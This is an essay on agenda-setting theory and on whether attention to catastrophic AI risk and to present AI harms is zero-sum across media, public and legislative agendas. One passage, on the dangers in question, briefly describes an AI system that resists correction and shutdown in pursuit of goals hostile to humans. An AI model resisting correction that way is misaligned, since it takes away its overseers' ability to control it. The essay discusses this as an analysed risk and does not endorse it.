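# Agenda-setting theory and whether attention to AI risks is zero-sum

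## What an agenda is, and what the dispute about AI risks is about

Agenda-setting theory is a body of research on how a few issues come to occupy the public, the press and governments while most go unnoticed. Communication scholars and political scientists developed it separately, and both use "agenda" to mean the set of issues that a given body is paying attention to at a given time, whether or not anyone planned it. McCombs, one of the theory's two founders, describes a newspaper's agenda in his overview *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* as its pattern of coverage over a week, a month or a year, which results from countless daily decisions by different journalists.

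The theory bears on an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people warn that AI could kill everyone or escape human control, while others point to the damage that AI systems already do. The argument is about whether attention to one of these dangers takes attention from the other or raises attention to AI as a whole. The answer depends a good deal on whose attention is in question.

### Media, public and policy agendas

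Researchers usually distinguish three agendas, a division that Weiss (2009), in *Agenda-Setting Theory*, credits to the communication scholars Everett Rogers and James Dearing. The media agenda is what news outlets cover and how prominently. The public agenda is what ordinary people regard as the important issues. Pollsters often measure it with a version of an old Gallup question, "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" The policy agenda is the list of issues that lawmakers and officials are seriously dealing with. An issue's salience is its prominence or importance to any of these groups at a given time. Editors signal salience through headline size and front-page placement, and broadcasters through running order and airtime.

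The policy agenda is the hardest of these to define. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, argue that there are many political agendas, since a parliament, a ministry and a party each have their own. They also separate symbolic agendas (speeches, press briefings, hearings) from substantial ones (laws, budgets). This second distinction explains why earlier studies disagreed. Of 19 studies on whether news coverage moves politicians' agendas, almost half found a strong effect and four found hardly any. The researchers who found strong effects had measured what politicians talked about, while those who looked at legislation and spending found much weaker effects.

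Walgrave and Van Aelst's explanation is that members of the public can shift attention without committing any resources, because for them attention is just caring about something, but politicians have to move time, staff and money, usually against resistance. So a finding about newspapers or voters may not hold for a legislature, and much of the AI dispute consists of people applying such findings to legislatures anyway.

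### What McCombs and Shaw found in Chapel Hill

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding evidence for agenda-setting theory in a 1972 article, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also analysed the political news in the outlets those voters used: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. The order of issues in the voters' answers matched the order in the coverage almost perfectly.

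The standard measure for such a comparison is the correlation between the two rankings, which is +1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. According to McCombs, more than 300 published studies followed the first one, and the vast majority of their comparisons produced correlations of +0.50 or higher.

McCombs and Shaw took their result to mean that the media teach the public what matters, but the correlation alone could not establish that. Editors might have been covering what readers already cared about, or editors and readers might both have been reacting to the same events. Weiss gives the example of an earthquake or a war, which can put an issue on all three agendas at once without any of them influencing the others. A much later experiment showed that news coverage does cause public discussion, at least on Twitter. In *How the News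 Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small news outlets and had groups of them publish articles on approved subjects on randomly chosen dates. Twitter discussion in the broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week.

Another limit of the Chapel Hill result, which matters more for the question about AI, is that a ranking of issues doesn't measure how much attention they get in total. The voters' ranking would have been the same if they had all been thinking about politics twice as much. One issue can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so a ranked agenda makes attention look zero-sum whether or not the total changes.

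The media also do not always succeed in shaping what the public considers important. McCombs cites the heavy coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which most Americans refused to treat as relevant to judging the president's performance. Agenda-setting effects are strongest among people with a high need for orientation, meaning that they find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. In one set of figures, the correlation with newspaper coverage rose from +0.29 among people with a low need for orientation to +0.68 among those with a high need. Walgrave and Van Aelst add that the media matter more for issues people cannot observe for themselves. People can lose work to a chatbot and see that risk firsthand, but nobody has experienced human extinction, so news coverage probably influences worry about extinction more than worry about job loss.

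Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field expanded from the salience of issues to the salience of their attributes, meaning the particular aspects of an issue that coverage brings out. AI's dangers could be treated as either issues or attributes. If AI is the issue and extinction and deepfakes are attributes of it, a news story about either danger is also a story about AI. If each danger is a separate issue, they seem to compete for attention from the start. Both descriptions are defensible, but choosing one already favors a particular answer to whether attention to AI risks is zero-sum.

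### The dangers in question

Present AI harms are those that AI systems already cause or are starting to cause. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the examples of facial recognition that can be used to track people and curtail their freedoms, and image generators that produce convincing pictures of events that never happened. Present harms also include job loss, biased decisions and harm to children.

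Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes to it. The first is accident or misuse, above all with weapons. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which a repurposed AI system for designing medicines generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The second is an AI system that pursues goals at odds with human interests and resists correction because it cannot achieve those goals if people switch it off. Warnings about the second route reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduces his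 post, which shows 170 million views, and a reply from Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

The dispute is over whether these two sets of dangers compete for attention. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and the use of AI in war. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss economic and social upheaval. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, makes a milder objection. It takes long-term risks seriously but criticizes the "outsized attention" that superintelligence gets while existing models already need governing. People who fear catastrophe,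 in turn, complain that more immediate and familiar issues crowd it out. They can point to the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers moved away from existential risk after two years of international conferences focused on safety. GZERO Media's *Ok doomer*, by contrast, calls the two sets of concerns compatible. It reports the view of MIT professor Max Tegmark that people worried about losing control of AI have to support those who warn about immediate harms in order to win them as allies.

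Swoboda and colleagues set out the complaint about extinction talk as a formal argument, which they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that such talk has four effects: it feeds hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they push for self-regulation, it helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and it leads politicians to aim their bills at future systems. The second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. Only the last two effects are about how attention is divided. The first is about money and the second about who gets heard, so a critic could be right about both even if coverage of bias and job loss never fell. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction could occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works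 at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk, so the conclusion does not come from a neutral source.

### Three claims inside "zero-sum"

Scott Alexander, a blogger who rejects the distraction charge, words it most literally in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), as the claim that every inch of newspaper space spent on human extinction is an inch less for plagiarism and water use. That sentence combines three claims that need separate evidence.

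The first is that all attention is limited, which is hardly controversial. A newspaper has only so many pages, and a day has only so many hours. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) treats limits of attention and resources as the basic reason only some problems reach a government's agenda.

The second claim is that attention to AI as a whole is fixed, and the third is that a gain for one AI concern is a loss for another. The communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu built a mathematical model in which issues compete for a limited public agenda. But even a strict limit on the whole agenda does not determine how attention to one AI concern affects attention to another.

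Suppose a public has a fixed 100 units of attention. Let *C* be the units that go to catastrophic AI risk, *P* the units that go to present AI harms, and *O* the units that go to everything unrelated to AI. Then *C* + *P* + *O* = 100, and any rise in *C* must equal the combined fall in *P* and *O*. But *P* doesn't have to fall, because the attention could come from football or from a war that has ended. The numbers below are invented, and each row adds up to 100.

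| Situation | Catastrophic AI risk | Present AI harms | All AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 10 | 90 |
| Both AI concerns gain | 8 | 7 | 15 | 85 |
| One gains exactly what the other loses | 8 | 2 | 10 | 90 |
| One gains, the other loses a little | 8 | 5 | 13 | 87 |

Only the third row is zero-sum within AI. In the second, attention is limited, but the subjects that lose it are unrelated to AI. The last row could be a case of displacement (a fall in attention to one issue caused by a rise in attention to another) even though attention to AI grew overall, so the third claim can be partly true where the second is false.

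The third claim does not follow from the second either. Plenty of attention to AI goes to topics unrelated to danger, such as product launches, share prices and tips for writing better prompts. If total attention to AI were fixed, extinction and job loss could both gain attention at the expense of those topics.

The first claim implies the second only for bodies that deal solely with AI, such as an AI summit, a legislature's AI committee or a newspaper's AI desk. They have no other subjects to drop, so if their time is limited, their attention to AI is too. The Paris summit was such a body, so it is a poor guide to what happens in a general newspaper or a parliament, where AI is still one of many subjects.

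### Attention, concern, resources and policy

People on every side also conflate four things that can change independently. Attention is what people are looking at, reading or talking about. Concern is how worried they are. Resources are money, staff and working time. Policy here means what a government has enacted.

The 170 million views of Coxon's post measure attention, but they do not show how many viewers came away worried. Surveys can measure that concern. Alexander cites one from 2024 in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. A researcher could give that answer and then not think about the subject again for a month. Concern also has no obvious ceiling. Someone can grow more afraid of both deepfakes and extinction in the same week, and survey experiments on AI risk test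 this possibility. The "most important problem" question cannot capture it, because a person who names one problem cannot also name all the others.

Nobody can spend the same dollar or the same committee hour twice. So if attention to AI risks is zero-sum anywhere, it is most likely where people compete for resources and legislative time, and least likely in private worry.

*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. An announcement like this puts a proposal on the agenda but does not change the law. Signé stresses that many issues reach the agenda without leading to new policy, partly because a proposal usually needs a policy window, a short period in which its chances are unusually good. Signé also describes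 a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention only when people were discussing AI's economic side. Discussion of its ethics had no such effect.

People often use evidence about one of the four as proof about another. When Swoboda and colleagues argue that present harms have not lost out, they cite Google search trends (attention), continued funding for AI ethics organisations (resources), and bills on deepfakes that California's governor signed around the time he vetoed one on catastrophic risk (policy). But a governor can sign a deepfake bill in a year when the press has lost interest in deepfakes, and a charity can run for some time on grants it won when its cause was popular. Critics on the other side make the same kind of inference when they count headlines about extinction and conclude that regulators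 have stopped working on bias.

People hold three views on how attention to one AI risk affects attention to others. The first is that concerns displace one another, so a surge of alarm about extinction reduces attention to bias, jobs or children's safety, and vice versa. The second is that concerns draw attention to one another, because people who become interested in AI through one risk go on to notice the others. The third is that neither pattern holds in general, and the effect depends on when a concern gains attention and in which institution.

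## The case that AI risks compete for a fixed amount of attention

The idea that problems crowd one another out is much older than the argument about AI. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) proposed that public attention is "a scarce resource" for which problems compete. They asked why the public cared more about laboratory animals than about the indigenous peoples of Latin America, who were losing their cultures and in some places their lives. The amount of harm could not explain the difference, and calling one problem more "important" only restated the question. People who complain that talk of extinction crowds out bias or job loss rely on some version of Hilgartner and Bosk's idea, usually without its original qualifications.

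### Limited room in public arenas

The competition takes place in what Hilgartner and Bosk call public arenas, the institutions where people define and argue about problems, such as newspapers, television news, courts, legislatures, foundations, campaign groups and the research community. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many issues it can attend to at once. Newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited income, and committees have limited hearing time. Individuals are limited by their time, their money and their "surplus compassion", the often small amount of concern they have left after dealing with pressing problems in their own lives.

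The number of social problems that a society recognizes therefore depends on how much room its institutions have for them, rather than on how many harmful conditions exist. Unless that room grows, when one problem gains attention, one or more others tend to lose it.

A problem is more likely to get attention if it is dramatic, new, linked to something the culture already worries about, or backed by powerful people. Success also spreads from arena to arena, because journalists read one another's work and politicians watch both the press and the polls. A few very successful problems can therefore take up a large part of most arenas at once. But even these can lose attention when audiences get bored or editors decide they have run enough on the subject. Boredom can also spread across a family of related problems. Hilgartner and Bosk give the example of warnings about carcinogens, which became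 so constant that some people seemed to conclude that life itself causes cancer, a claim that appeared on a bumper sticker of the time.

People also compete over how to define a problem. Deaths from drunk driving can be defined as a problem of reckless drivers, flimsy cars, badly designed roads or a country that depends too much on cars, and people who favor one of these definitions have reason to resist the others. Extinction and bias compete for space in the news, and they can also compete as definitions of what is wrong with AI. This second competition can continue even when there is plenty of space for both, because a lawmaker who has accepted one definition may see no need for the other.

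### Zhu's model of competing issues

Hilgartner and Bosk proposed their account as a set of hypotheses. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, expressed the competition as an equation and tested it. Zhu follows issues from the interest groups that raise them to the news media, then to the audience, and finally to policymakers, with room for fewer issues at each step. A network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had space for seven or eight.

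Cable channels and specialist newsletters were already adding to the supply of news in 1992, so Zhu considered whether the limit was disappearing. He thought not, because more outlets do not give the audience more time or a better memory. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they liked, people named four or five at most on average. Zhu therefore considered the audience's limit the fundamental one, which restricted the whole system however much the media produced. His argument still matters for the dispute over AI risks because the internet removed the limits of newsprint without giving readers more time.

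Zhu's equation describes how concern about one issue changes from one period to the next:

change in concern about an issue = *b* × the sum of (its past coverage × past concern about each rival) − *c* × the sum of (each rival's past coverage × past concern about the issue)

The first half represents recruitment, in which coverage of an issue wins over people who had been worried about something else. The more such people there are, the more it wins over. The second half represents defection, in which coverage of rival issues draws away people who had been worried about this one. The numbers *b* and *c* measure how strongly coverage produces each effect.

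In an invented case with one rival, 20% of the public is concerned about the issue and 30% about the rival. The news carries 10 stories on the issue and 40 on the rival, and *b* and *c* are both 0.005. Recruitment is 0.005 × 10 × 30, or 1.5 percentage points. Defection is 0.005 × 40 × 20, or 4 points. Concern about the issue therefore falls by 2.5 points, to 17.5%.

The rival's equation has the same two terms with the signs reversed, so concern about the rival rises by 2.5 points, to 32.5%, and the two issues' shares still add up to 50%. If coverage stays the same each week, the shares change more and more slowly until they settle at 10% for the first issue and 40% for the rival. At that point recruitment equals defection, and concern is divided between the issues in the same proportion as the stories.

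Doubling the coverage of both issues, to 20 and 80 stories, makes people move between them faster but leaves the total at 50%. In the equation, coverage can only move people who are already worried from one issue to the other. The model therefore assumes the fixed total that the displacement view needs, so a good fit to data cannot prove that the total is fixed.

Zhu tested it on the three problems Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news over 48 weeks, and compared the counts with answers to the "most important problem" question in national polls.

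As he expected, the deficit and the war each drew concern away from the other, with about equal strength but at different times. Deficit coverage reduced concern about the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. War coverage reduced concern about the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again when the military buildup made war look imminent.

By contrast, coverage of the deficit and of the war both raised concern about the recession. Zhu's explanation was that reporters covering either issue often speculated about damage to the economy, so their stories were partly about the recession. He called this pattern one-way attraction. In his model the pool of people is closed, so even this gain is a transfer of people from worrying about the war or the deficit to worrying about the recession.

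Zhu concludes that competition is the norm because four of the six relationships between the issues ran in the predicted direction. That count is generous, since two of the four, the effects of recession coverage on the other issues, were not statistically significant. Of the four significant relationships, two showed competition and two showed the opposite.

Zhu also had only 16 polls for the 48 weeks, and he estimated the values between polls by drawing straight lines. His three issues accounted for 40% of the answers on average, but he treated them as if they competed only with one another, an assumption he calls unrealistic. He warns that totals for a whole population may show a pattern that no individual follows. For example, the share worried about the deficit can fall while the share worried about the war rises, even if nobody switched from one to the other.

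### Later evidence from television, polls and a ferry disaster

McCombs and Zhu followed this up in 1995 with a study of how the American public agenda changed between 1954 and 1994. *Measuring the Volatility of the Political Agenda* (Camargo, John and colleagues, 2021) reports that McCombs and Zhu measured the agenda's capacity (the number of issues on it at once), diversity (how evenly attention is spread across them) and volatility (how quickly issues come and go). Diversity and volatility both rose over the four decades. Edy and Meirick later updated the work and also found greater diversity, but little change in volatility.

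The displacement view concerns both the capacity of the agenda and its diversity, which are easily confused. Camargo and colleagues propose a measure that helps to separate them, the effective number of issues. It equals 2 to the power *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the agenda, calculated as the negative sum of each issue's share of attention multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that share. An agenda of four issues with 25% each has an effective number of four. If one issue grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the effective number drops to about 2.6, even though all four issues are still on the agenda. A surge of alarm about extinction could similarly reduce the shares of attention that bias and job loss receive without pushing either off the agenda.

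The rise in diversity is weak evidence against the idea that big issues increasingly crowd out small ones. But it provides little evidence about whether total attention is fixed, because shares of attention, like rankings, do not measure the total.

A shock can draw attention away from other issues. Camargo and colleagues suggest that the dominance of terrorism after September 11, 2001 may explain why public health received so few resources. *Killer and Victim Issues* (Brosius and Kepplinger, 1995) compared two models of how such shocks affect the rest of the agenda. In the equal-displacement model, each additional story on a rising issue means one fewer story on the other issues combined, and the loss is spread across all of them. In the restructuring model, a surprising event creates a "killer issue" that drives several other issues off the agenda completely and doesn't affect the rest.

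Brosius and Kepplinger analyzed every news program on Germany's two main television stations during 1986, along with 53 weekly surveys about 16 issues. They looked for "killer issues", which gain attention at the expense of others. They found none in the coverage but some in public concern, where coverage of certain issues increased concern about them and decreased concern about others. This supports Zhu's view that the audience's capacity for issues is more limited than the newsroom's. But a killer issue doesn't reduce concern about every other issue. If extinction risk from AI were one, it could draw concern away from pensions and road repairs rather than from other AI risks.

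Neither of these studies looked at dangers that belong to the same story, but *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park, 2017) came closer. On April 16, 2014, the South Korean ferry *Sewol* capsized and more than 300 people died, most of them high-school students. The public was angry first at President Park Geun-hye's government, which had bungled the rescue, and then also at the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, who hid during a nationwide police search. Many Koreans suspected that the government and newspapers friendly to it were using Yu as a scapegoat.

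Jang and Park counted news articles, tweets and blog posts about the disaster over 122 days. After allowing for longer trends and the day of the week, they found that attention to the government was lower on days when attention to Yu was higher. In online news, a rise of one standard deviation in attention to Yu went with a fall of 0.29 standard deviations in attention to the government. The corresponding fall was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.25 in blogs. The pattern held in two conservative and two liberal newspapers, although the liberal ones had good reason to keep their readers' attention on the government.

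This is the best evidence in the older literature that two parts of one story can take attention from each other, even online, where space is unlimited. But it is a correlation, and something else may have moved both series. The coefficients also don't show how many stories about the government each story about Yu replaced, so they are evidence of a trade-off but not of a one-for-one exchange. Jang and Park took the Twitter result as a sign that the limit lies in human psychology, but they also found that tweets about Yu followed news coverage of him, so Twitter users may just have been copying the newspapers' trade-off.

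The comparison with AI is also flawed because blaming one party gives people a reason to blame another less, and worry doesn't work that way. If the ferry's owner caused the deaths, the government looks less guilty, but human extinction is no less likely because a chatbot harmed a teenager.

Later researchers have made Zhu's zero-sum result sound more consistent than it was. Jang and Park, for example, cite him as having found negative relationships among all three of his issues, but one of them, the recession, gained from coverage of the other two.

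### How the argument runs for AI

The displacement argument about AI became common in the summer of 2023. That spring, a widely read open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology, and leading researchers and executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Critics responded within weeks. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a longtime critic of the AI industry, said in June that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" from what regulation needs to solve. An editorial in *Nature* the same month said that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now."

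Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI systems, made a more specific claim in October. She objected to people who play down existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because this "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." She was talking about money and lawmakers' time, where it is easiest to argue that there is a limit. Because she was objecting to a ranking of dangers, her criticism does not obviously apply to someone who warns about extinction without belittling bias.

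Some AI executives made this argument, as well as the industry's critics. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about a takeover by superintelligent machines an absurd use of "the public's mindspace." Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not want speculative predictions to crowd out "proximate challenges." Their objections are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the industry promoted talk of extinction as a distraction for its own benefit.

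Most of these statements are assertions without a mechanism. An exception is a 2023 essay in *Noema* by the AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar. In response to the objection that society could prioritize all the risks, they argued that people and institutions have finite attention as well as finite resources. They added that "people also tend to take cues from each other about what to attend to," so attention concentrates on one subject instead of being divided sensibly among many. This is close to Hilgartner and Bosk's account because it combines a limit on the audience's attention with feedback that makes successful problems more successful. But the four researchers expected extinction talk to crowd out climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, all of which lie outside AI. Even if their mechanism is right, bias and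 job loss could still gain attention.

The argument returned after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) wrote that his warning had produced "the most hostile setting for sound public policy: mass panic." They asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws, and they distrusted proposals to let the largest AI companies coordinate a slowdown, which they compared to forming a cartel. Their complaint is mainly that panic leads to bad decisions, which could happen even if Congress had unlimited time for every other AI issue. Lennard's article on doomsaying, from the same year, is a clearer example of the displacement argument.

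Combined with the older research, the case is stronger than its advocates usually make it. Extinction is a dramatic subject, and it fits old stories about creations that turn on their makers. Famous scientists and rich companies warn about it. On Hilgartner and Bosk's account, a problem like that should win a place in one arena and then spread to the others. Bias in a hiring program is complicated and hard to film, and the people it hurts often have little influence. Editors who have just run three stories about AI may not want a fourth, and readers who are tired of AI warnings may skip it if it runs. If reporters, readers and lawmakers give AI a roughly fixed amount of attention, every dramatic warning leaves less for the duller dangers.

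### The same theory in reverse

Zhu's equation works the same way whichever issues are competing. In the worked example, the issue with 10 stories lost 2.5 points to the issue with 40. The example illustrates Buolamwini's complaint if the first issue is bias and the second is extinction. With the issues reversed, it illustrates the complaint of people who fear catastrophe, who say that deepfakes, copyright and chatbots for children take up the time that governments should spend on keeping control of AI.

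In an ordinary week, attention to present AI harms may well crowd out attention to extinction risk more than the reverse. Hilgartner and Bosk stress that a problem has to keep renewing its drama with new events or new symbols. Present harms constantly supply events, such as lawsuits, layoffs and fake videos. Extinction can't supply any before it happens, so people who warn about it depend on open letters, resignations and alarming test results, and each open letter is less novel than the last. Present harms also have an advantage in what Hilgartner and Bosk call "surplus compassion", the limited concern people can muster for causes beyond their immediate worries. Parents worry about what a chatbot is telling their child, and workers about their own jobs, before they worry about the species.

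So the theory predicts that catastrophic AI risk will get a great deal of attention in short bursts and lose ground between them. Critics who look at the bursts will see extinction crowding out everything else, while those who look at the months between will see other issues crowding out extinction. Both could be right about displacement, but the theory doesn't support either side's further claim that its own cause generally loses.

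### Whether AI dangers draw on one pool

The displacement view is right only if attention to one AI risk comes mainly from attention to other AI risks, because a loss spread across the whole agenda is barely noticeable for any one subject. In the earlier example, the public has 100 units of attention, and catastrophic AI risk doubles from 4 units to 8. If all other subjects lose attention in proportion to their size, present harms fall only from 6 units to 5.75, even though attention is strictly zero-sum. If all four units came from present harms, present harms would fall to 2.

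Hilgartner and Bosk saw this difficulty in their own theory. They wrote that competition for a place on the evening news is fierce, but that any two problems may compete only weakly with each other, because each takes up a small part of the total capacity. They also asked whether some problems help each other grow, but did not answer this. They gave a similar example, in which environmental campaigners, industry lobbyists, regulators and specialist journalists often oppose one another but also create work for one another, and together make the environment a bigger issue.

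An AI summit or a newspaper's AI desk plausibly has a fixed amount of attention to divide among AI risks. Saturation is a reason to expect something similar among ordinary readers, if they group all AI warnings together as some Americans apparently grouped all warnings about cancer. But saturation would reduce attention to every AI risk, including extinction, rather than shift it from one risk to another.

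Older evidence on related problems also gives little support to the idea of a fixed pool of attention. Zhu mentions a study which found that news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing, though the three might be expected to compete for the same health reporters and anxious readers. In Zhu's own data, the recession gained attention from war coverage because the two were connected and reporters said so. The dangers of AI are connected too, and an article about a company's reckless testing can alarm people about both extinction and their children's safety. The main counterexample is the *Sewol* study, which involved two possible targets for the same blame.

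### Whether the pool grows

The displacement view also depends on the pool of attention staying about the same size. If a warning about extinction brings in people who had never thought about AI, present harms can get more attention than before even if some of their old audience turns to extinction risk.

None of the classic studies rules this out. Zhu's polls could have shown the three issues growing together at the expense of other problems, but his method assumed that the three competed only with one another. Much of the war's gain may have come from the 60% of answers that he left out. Brosius and Kepplinger assumed that media and audiences have limited capacity, and asked how new issues displace old ones. Jang and Park also assumed that the total coverage of the ferry disaster was fixed.

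There is also some reason to expect total attention to AI risks to grow. *Consensus without focus* (Meirick and Edy, 2019) argues that news coverage can broaden the public's agenda by giving people shared worries about problems outside their own experience. Extinction is such a problem, and so is algorithmic bias for people it has never harmed. People could worry about more problems without worrying more in total, if each problem gets less attention. Still, a broader agenda is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of slots in which each new issue must displace another. Google searches for algorithmic bias also rose after the extinction warnings of 2023, which would be unexpected if AI risks shared a fixed amount of attention.

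The amount of attention available for AI risks is probably more fixed in the short term than in the long term. A single newscast has limited time, so an additional story about AI has to replace another story. Over a few years, the amount can grow as news organizations hire reporters, foundations start programs and legislatures set up committees. Hilgartner and Bosk describe research on early reporting about pollution, when environmental stories did not fit the categories that newspapers used, and many had neither a natural place in the paper nor a reporter to write them. A newspaper that sets up an AI desk provides both for stories about any AI risk, but those stories then have to compete for the desk's time.

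## How limited legislative time makes issues compete

The displacement view is strongest inside a legislature, where all issues share a limited supply of floor time, committee time, staff time and political effort, known as legislative bandwidth. A proposal becomes law only after a majority votes for it in a formal session, a chamber can hold only one vote at a time, and a senator can't sit in two hearings at once. A newspaper has more freedom, because it can respond to a surge of interest in AI by putting more articles on its website.

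### From a member's office to the floor

A bill in the US Congress usually begins in a member's office, where staff time is scarce. Members can introduce as many bills as they like, but someone has to learn the subject, talk to interested groups and settle the wording. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent aides to cover everything from farm subsidies to veterans' care, so an aide who handles AI usually has other subjects too.

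*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on what gets state legislative offices to spend time on AI. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical one. The researchers recorded who clicked on links and who signed up for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher for expert information and 34% higher for stories, and the researchers judged the two equally effective.

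The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, but in Schiff's study of Congress and social media, only public discussion of AI's economic side led policymakers' attention. The difference may arise because an aide can open an email about ethics without giving up anything else on the week's schedule.

Offices in more professional legislatures, which generally have more staff and longer sessions, engaged more with both stories and expert information, as one would expect if staff time limits engagement. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more, so novelty seems to have mattered more than fatigue at that stage. But the experiment measured interest rather than bills, and it did not test whether an office that reads about one AI danger then ignores another.

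Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to one or more committees. Committees have time for only some of the bills they receive, and the chair largely decides which ones get a hearing, where witnesses testify, or a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on.

AI bills go to many different committees. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists examples from the Congress elected in 2024. A Senate bill on parental controls for chatbots went to the commerce committee, one on copyrighted training data to the judiciary committee, and one on reporting layoffs caused by AI to the committee that handles labor. These committees have different chairs and staffs, so work on one bill need not delay the others. The labor committee also received two bills on measuring AI's effects on work. In committee, a jobs bill may compete more with other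 jobs bills than with a bill about extinction.

Sponsors of a broad bill have to compete for time on several committees' schedules. The American Leadership in AI Act covers safety standards, whistleblowers, deepfakes, job displacement and research, and the House referred it to seven committees.

A committee's approval doesn't guarantee a vote by the full chamber. Whether a bill gets one depends mainly on the majority party's leaders, who can ask their members to take only so many difficult votes and can negotiate only so many compromises at once. A task force of political scientists, writing for LegBranch, notes that House leaders have more power than they did in an earlier era, though it found no clear evidence that this has made the House less productive. An AI bill's chances therefore depend heavily on a few people's priorities.

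The last scarce resource is floor time, the hours in which the whole chamber debates and votes. The political scientist Gary Cox explains its importance by imagining a legislature without committees, leaders or limits on debate (*La organización de las legislaturas democráticas*, 2008, the Spanish version of an essay on how democratic legislatures organize themselves). Every bill there needs some floor time to pass, so once members want to pass more than a small number of bills, a bottleneck forms and only some get through.

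Any member can block a bill by talking, so each has reason to delay it until the others make concessions. As a result, a chamber that officially decides by majority comes close to needing unanimity. Members also want to use floor time to impress their voters, which leaves even less time for passing laws.

Cox argues that busy legislatures deal with limited time by making their members' powers unequal. They restrict ordinary members' power to delay and give certain office-holders special power over what comes up for a vote. The British House of Commons did this in the nineteenth century, and the US House did so near the end of that century. The US Senate has gone less far, and a determined minority can still use up days on a single bill. Office-holders can decide how to use the limited time, but time they give to one contested bill is no longer available for another.

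Some bills take less time than others, however, because both chambers have quick procedures for bills that almost nobody opposes. Two modest bills on AI research may therefore barely compete for time, while a ban on superintelligent AI and strict limits on automated hiring would each involve a long fight.

Members of Congress introduce far more bills than Congress holds hearings or passes laws. The data behind *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) include 147,925 bills from 1973 to 1998, or about 11,400 per two-year Congress. Over somewhat longer postwar periods, an average Congress held about 2,450 hearings and passed about 670 laws. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced roughly 16,000 bills and 274 became law, or about one in 60.

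In Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Heonuk Ha found 204 AI bills in Congress from 2021 to 2024, 113 in the House and 91 in the Senate. That is about 100 per Congress, or less than 1% of all bills. At the overall rate for 2023 and 2024, fewer than two in 100 would become law, and Ha says the success rate of AI bills was in fact very low.

### Business that comes before AI

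Congress has already committed much of its calendar, so most AI bills compete for the time that remains. In *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature*, Adler and Wilkerson (2013) call some issues "compulsory", such as renewing expiring programs, funding the government each year, and responding to wars or disasters. When agenda space is scarce, time spent on these issues leaves less for others. They therefore doubt that a member who gets many bills passed is necessarily a skillful legislator, since the member is often a caretaker whose committee is responsible for a program that needed renewing.

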